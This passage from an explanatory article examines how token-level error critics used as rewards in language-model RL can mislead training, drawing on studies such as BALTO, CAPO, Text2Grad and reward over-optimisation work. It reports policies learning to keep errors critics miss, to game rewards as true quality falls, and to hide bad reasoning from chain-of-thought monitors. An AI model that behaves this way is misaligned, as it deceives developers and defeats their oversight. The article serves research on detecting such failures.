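With the true rewards, the vague answer's score rises about 26 times as fast as the full answer's, and the policy soon gives the vague answer nearly every time. The average reward is then close to 0.8. Progress almost stops because the full answer is extremely rare and only slightly better than average. If a critic mistakenly gives the vague answer −1, only the full answer's score rises. Shang and colleagues prove that training can take arbitrarily longer with the true reward than with the mistaken one, if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

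They also found the effect in a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to follow two instructions in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the model could learn only the easy one with partial credit, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work well. In some cases with one easy instruction, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so this isn't a general argument against partial credit.

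### Does the theory apply to error marks?

The theory covers rewards for complete answers. If a training program adds up a critic's marks without discounting, the total is a reward for the complete answer, so much of the reasoning still applies. A false mark should change little in an answer that was already worse than average, might help in a mediocre answer, and does harm in the best answer.

The theory doesn't apply to methods that use marks directly as advantages. BALTO's advantages sum to zero in any answer that contains both wrong and supported tokens, so their total doesn't indicate which answer is better.

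The theorem about rare answers concerns the combined probability of all the answers the critic misjudges. A mistake about a single long answer is harmless, because the policy may never write that answer again. But a critic that always marks a certain correct phrase as an error lowers the reward of every answer containing it, and together those answers may be common. The theorem also requires their combined probability to be exponentially smaller for longer training runs, so it doesn't guarantee that a rare loophole stays rare in a long one.

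The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network. The main theorem also assumes that answers share no features. But a vague answer about the Danube shares many features with a full one, so learning the vague answer may make the full one more likely. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre answer needn't hinder learning when it resembles the best one.

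In other experiments, on how developers choose a reward model, they trained four small language models against 13 reward models each and checked whether a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers predicted how much the language model improved. They also tried a revised measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking against the reward model if all the worse answers score below the language model's average, since training will probably make those answers less likely anyway. The revised measure usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation with improvement never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They used a large reward model's scores as the ground truth, so their measure of improvement was also imperfect.

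A critic that marks errors may get a high F1 score on a benchmark and still train a policy poorly. Testing the critic on the policy's own answers would be more relevant.

### Errors the policy learns to keep

Training removes the errors a critic catches and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose 10 of every 100 claims in a policy's financial answers are false. Five are wrong figures, and the critic catches 90% of these. The other five are wrong explanations of why a figure changed, and it catches only 10% of them. After some training, the numbers might look like this:

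| Per 100 claims | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong figures | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong explanations | 5 | 4 |
| Errors the critic marks | 5 | 0.85 |
| Share of errors it misses | 50% | 81% |

Errors have fallen by 55%, but the critic's marks show a fall of 83%. Most of the remaining errors are of a kind the critic can't detect. The policy hasn't exploited this weakness yet, but it could start replacing wrong figures with wrong explanations, since penalizing a figure can make other errors more likely in its place.

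If training continues for long enough, the real quality of the answers can fall while the reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those. As the policies moved further from where they started, the large model's scores first rose and then fell. The maths policy trained with PURE on step scores alone failed in a similar way.

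Keeping a reward for the final result is the most direct remedy, because it can penalise an answer even if the critic finds nothing wrong with it. This reward has to be large enough compared with the rewards from the critic's marks. In CAPO, the policy wrote long series of easy steps when the penalty for a wrong step was too large. Documents and open questions usually have no result that a program can check, so a developer could have a second model score the whole answer, but that only helps with errors the second model can detect and the critic can't.

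Penalising the errors a critic marks in a model's visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative, because the policy may stop writing down bad thoughts without changing what it does. OpenAI has a policy against directly grading a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, during RL, but hasn't always managed to follow it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders had access to the chains of thought in some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has also accidentally graded chains of thought. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company evaluates how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment.

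A maths critic such as CAPO's has to read the reasoning because it marks the steps. Its penalties at least target false equations rather than statements of intent, and the policy needs most of its working to reach the right answer. But a policy could still learn to skip the kinds of steps that the critic tends to mark as wrong.

### A fixed critic and a changing policy

A critic can become less useful as the policy improves, even if the critic's error rates stay the same, because a larger share of its marks penalize correct text. Suppose training reduces the number of wrong tokens from 28 to 5 per 1,000. A critic that finds 90% of the wrong tokens and marks 3% of the correct ones then makes 4.5 true marks and about 30 false ones per 1,000 tokens. About 13% of its marks are right, compared with 46% at the start of training.

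BALTO is especially exposed to this late in training, because a false mark in an answer without errors determines that answer's entire update.

The policy can also learn to avoid text that the critic tends to mark by mistake. After the 8B model was trained with BALTO on RAGTruth, the critic found no false claims in 98.4% of its answers. In the human check, nearly a fifth of the claims that this critic marked false were actually supported. A critic that makes such mistakes would probably have rejected more answers if the policy had not learned to leave out some of the supported claims that the critic misjudges. That may be one reason nearly 29% of the trained model's answers failed the informativeness test, which compares them with the untrained model's.

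The critic's error rates can also rise as the policy's writing drifts away from what the critic learned to judge. Text2Grad finishes training its critic before RL begins. For code, the critic learned from programs written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, then marked programs written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that kept changing during RL. Chen and colleagues blamed this kind of drift when step-score methods did worse than plain GRPO.

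The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the harm from the critic's mistakes, but it limits good changes as much as bad ones. Wang and colleagues adjusted its strength during training to aim for a KL divergence of 6 for summaries, 3 for open questions and 1 for code. They chose the strict target for code to keep the programs' meaning intact, but it also kept the policy closer to the programs it wrote at the start.

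Retraining the critic on the policy's latest answers deals with drift more directly. It needs new labels each time, which is one of the reasons DeepSeek gave for dropping process reward models. The expense may be manageable for a critic like Text2Grad's, since GPT-4o's original labels cost less than half a cent per example. New labels would realign the critic with GPT-4o, but the critic would still learn GPT-4o's own mistakes, including any tendency to overlook wrong explanations.

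### Checking with a separate judge

A developer can't detect these problems by watching the critic's marks, because the marks become rarer whether the policy corrects its errors or hides them. A judge that played no part in training can at least show when fewer marks no longer mean fewer errors. If the critic's scores keep rising while the judge's level off or fall, the developer has reason to stop training or retrain the critic.

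For this reason, Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3.2 for some of their final comparisons. Shang and colleagues kept the reward model they used as ground truth out of training, and repeated the evaluation with a GPT model as the judge. But two models can share blind spots, as the translation metrics studied by Pombal and colleagues appeared to. A judge also becomes less independent if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose which version of the policy to keep.

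People can also review the critic's marks, but this reveals only the false ones. To find errors the critic missed, someone has to read the unmarked text. In the example with 28 wrong tokens per 1,000, the critic misses about three, spread over some 946 unmarked tokens. A reader would have to check well over 300 of those tokens for each error found.
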